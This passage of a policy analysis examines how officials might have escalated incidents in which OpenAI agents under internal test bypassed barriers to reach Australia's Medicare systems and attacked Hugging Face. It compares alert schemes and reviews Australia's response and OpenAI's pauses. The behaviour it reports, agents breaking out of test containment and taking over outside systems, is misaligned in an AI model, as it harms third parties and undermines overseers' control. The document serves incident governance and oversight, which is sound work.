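The Medicare case alone would give officials little reason to escalate under the Gomez framework, because the known harm was minor and confined to one country. They would probably either settle on an alert for a near miss, because agents could do the same to a more sensitive system elsewhere, or discard the case if they thought severe harm unlikely.

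The answer changes if officials also consider the Hugging Face attack, which began 23 days after the Medicare access. That gap is within the shortest period the framework uses for linking incidents. In both cases, an OpenAI agent in an internal test bypassed a barrier to get information. If officials accept this as a common root cause, they should treat the harm as spanning at least two countries and escalate.

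In August, only OpenAI could have made this connection. It discovered the Medicare access while re-examining old tests because of the Hugging Face incident. If American officials had kept their alert at level 2 and asked OpenAI to report any related incident, they should have heard about the Medicare access by the middle of the month. They would then have needed a reliable way to tell Australia.

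The independent review could not fill this gap. OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to examine only events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so their 91-page analysis didn't cover June. A government that commissioned such a review could have set a longer period, but it would still have depended on OpenAI for the records.

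| Scheme | Hugging Face | Medicare | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four levels | Level 2 on 16 July, level 3 on 20 July | Level 2 as soon as officials know | Level 3 doesn't say whether to suspend public or internal models |
| Escalate, alert or discard | Alert on 16 July, or escalate on a strict reading | Probably alert alone, escalate when linked to Hugging Face | It doesn't cover what to ask of the developer |
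| Level plus menu | The same levels, with a halt to the tests at level 3 | The same level, with no need for the menu unless the agents could still get out | Somebody must have listed internal tests beforehand |

The three schemes would have handled these incidents more similarly than their designs suggest, and the menu would have had a real advantage only on 20 July. All would have started with a meeting and questions, and none could have started until somebody reported the incident.

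### What governments did

Australia acted once its leaders heard the news. In late September, Albanese complained to Altman and ordered a rapid review. A taskforce led by his department examined whether the government's procedures suited AI-related cyber incidents, and a separate forensic investigation began.

On 10 November the government accepted the review's 18 recommendations. It plans to create an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies that fail to report incidents quickly or refuse independent checks of their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. It is also considering making it a crime for companies to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. The federal police have not opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI and said they had received no formal report of a crime.

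These plans are less definite than some headlines suggested. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) points out that the recommendation on reporting asks the government to "consider" a mandatory, time-bound duty. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review sets no start date. The government expects to put national AI standards to parliament in 2027. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says companies that report promptly may get some protection from penalties, which would give them a reason to report before they have investigated everything.

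By its own account, OpenAI has since given notice faster. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that the company had reported another unauthorised access to the New South Wales government within 48 hours. He credited new monitoring that raises an alarm when a model under test uses the internet in unexpected ways. This is only one case, but it suggests that better monitoring could shorten delays like the long period in which nobody knew about the Medicare access.

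OpenAI describes the July shutdowns in the Hugging Face case as its own response to what it had found, and it mentions no government request in its account of those days. It may still have been in contact with officials privately.

### Did voluntary pauses do the work of a suspension request?

If officials had made a level 3 request on 20 July, OpenAI would already have been doing most of what they wanted. It began stopping the tests within a day of the 19 July alert, and on 20 July it cut its research systems' access to the outside world.

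A request could still have added a deadline and a complete list of models. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family, but six days later it found another version and shut that down too. It stopped all training and use of the main research model on 25 July. The network restrictions had already reduced the danger by then, so a firm deadline would probably have improved safety only modestly.

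OpenAI announced a training pause on 18 August, 29 days after it linked its agents to Hugging Face. This was too late to contain the attack, though the pause could give engineers time to improve their safeguards. It was also no substitute for telling governments what had happened. OpenAI had found the Medicare access a week before the announcement, but Australia did not hear about it until 23 days after the announcement.

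OpenAI's least successful pause came before the attack. It took the compromised software store offline on 5 July and restarted its cyber tests two days later, after deciding for itself that the repairs were good enough. A government request could have made the restart depend on an independent check. The checkers might have missed the weakness that the agents used next, since it was previously unknown. But they could have asked why agents that had just taken over one system should have any route to the internet.
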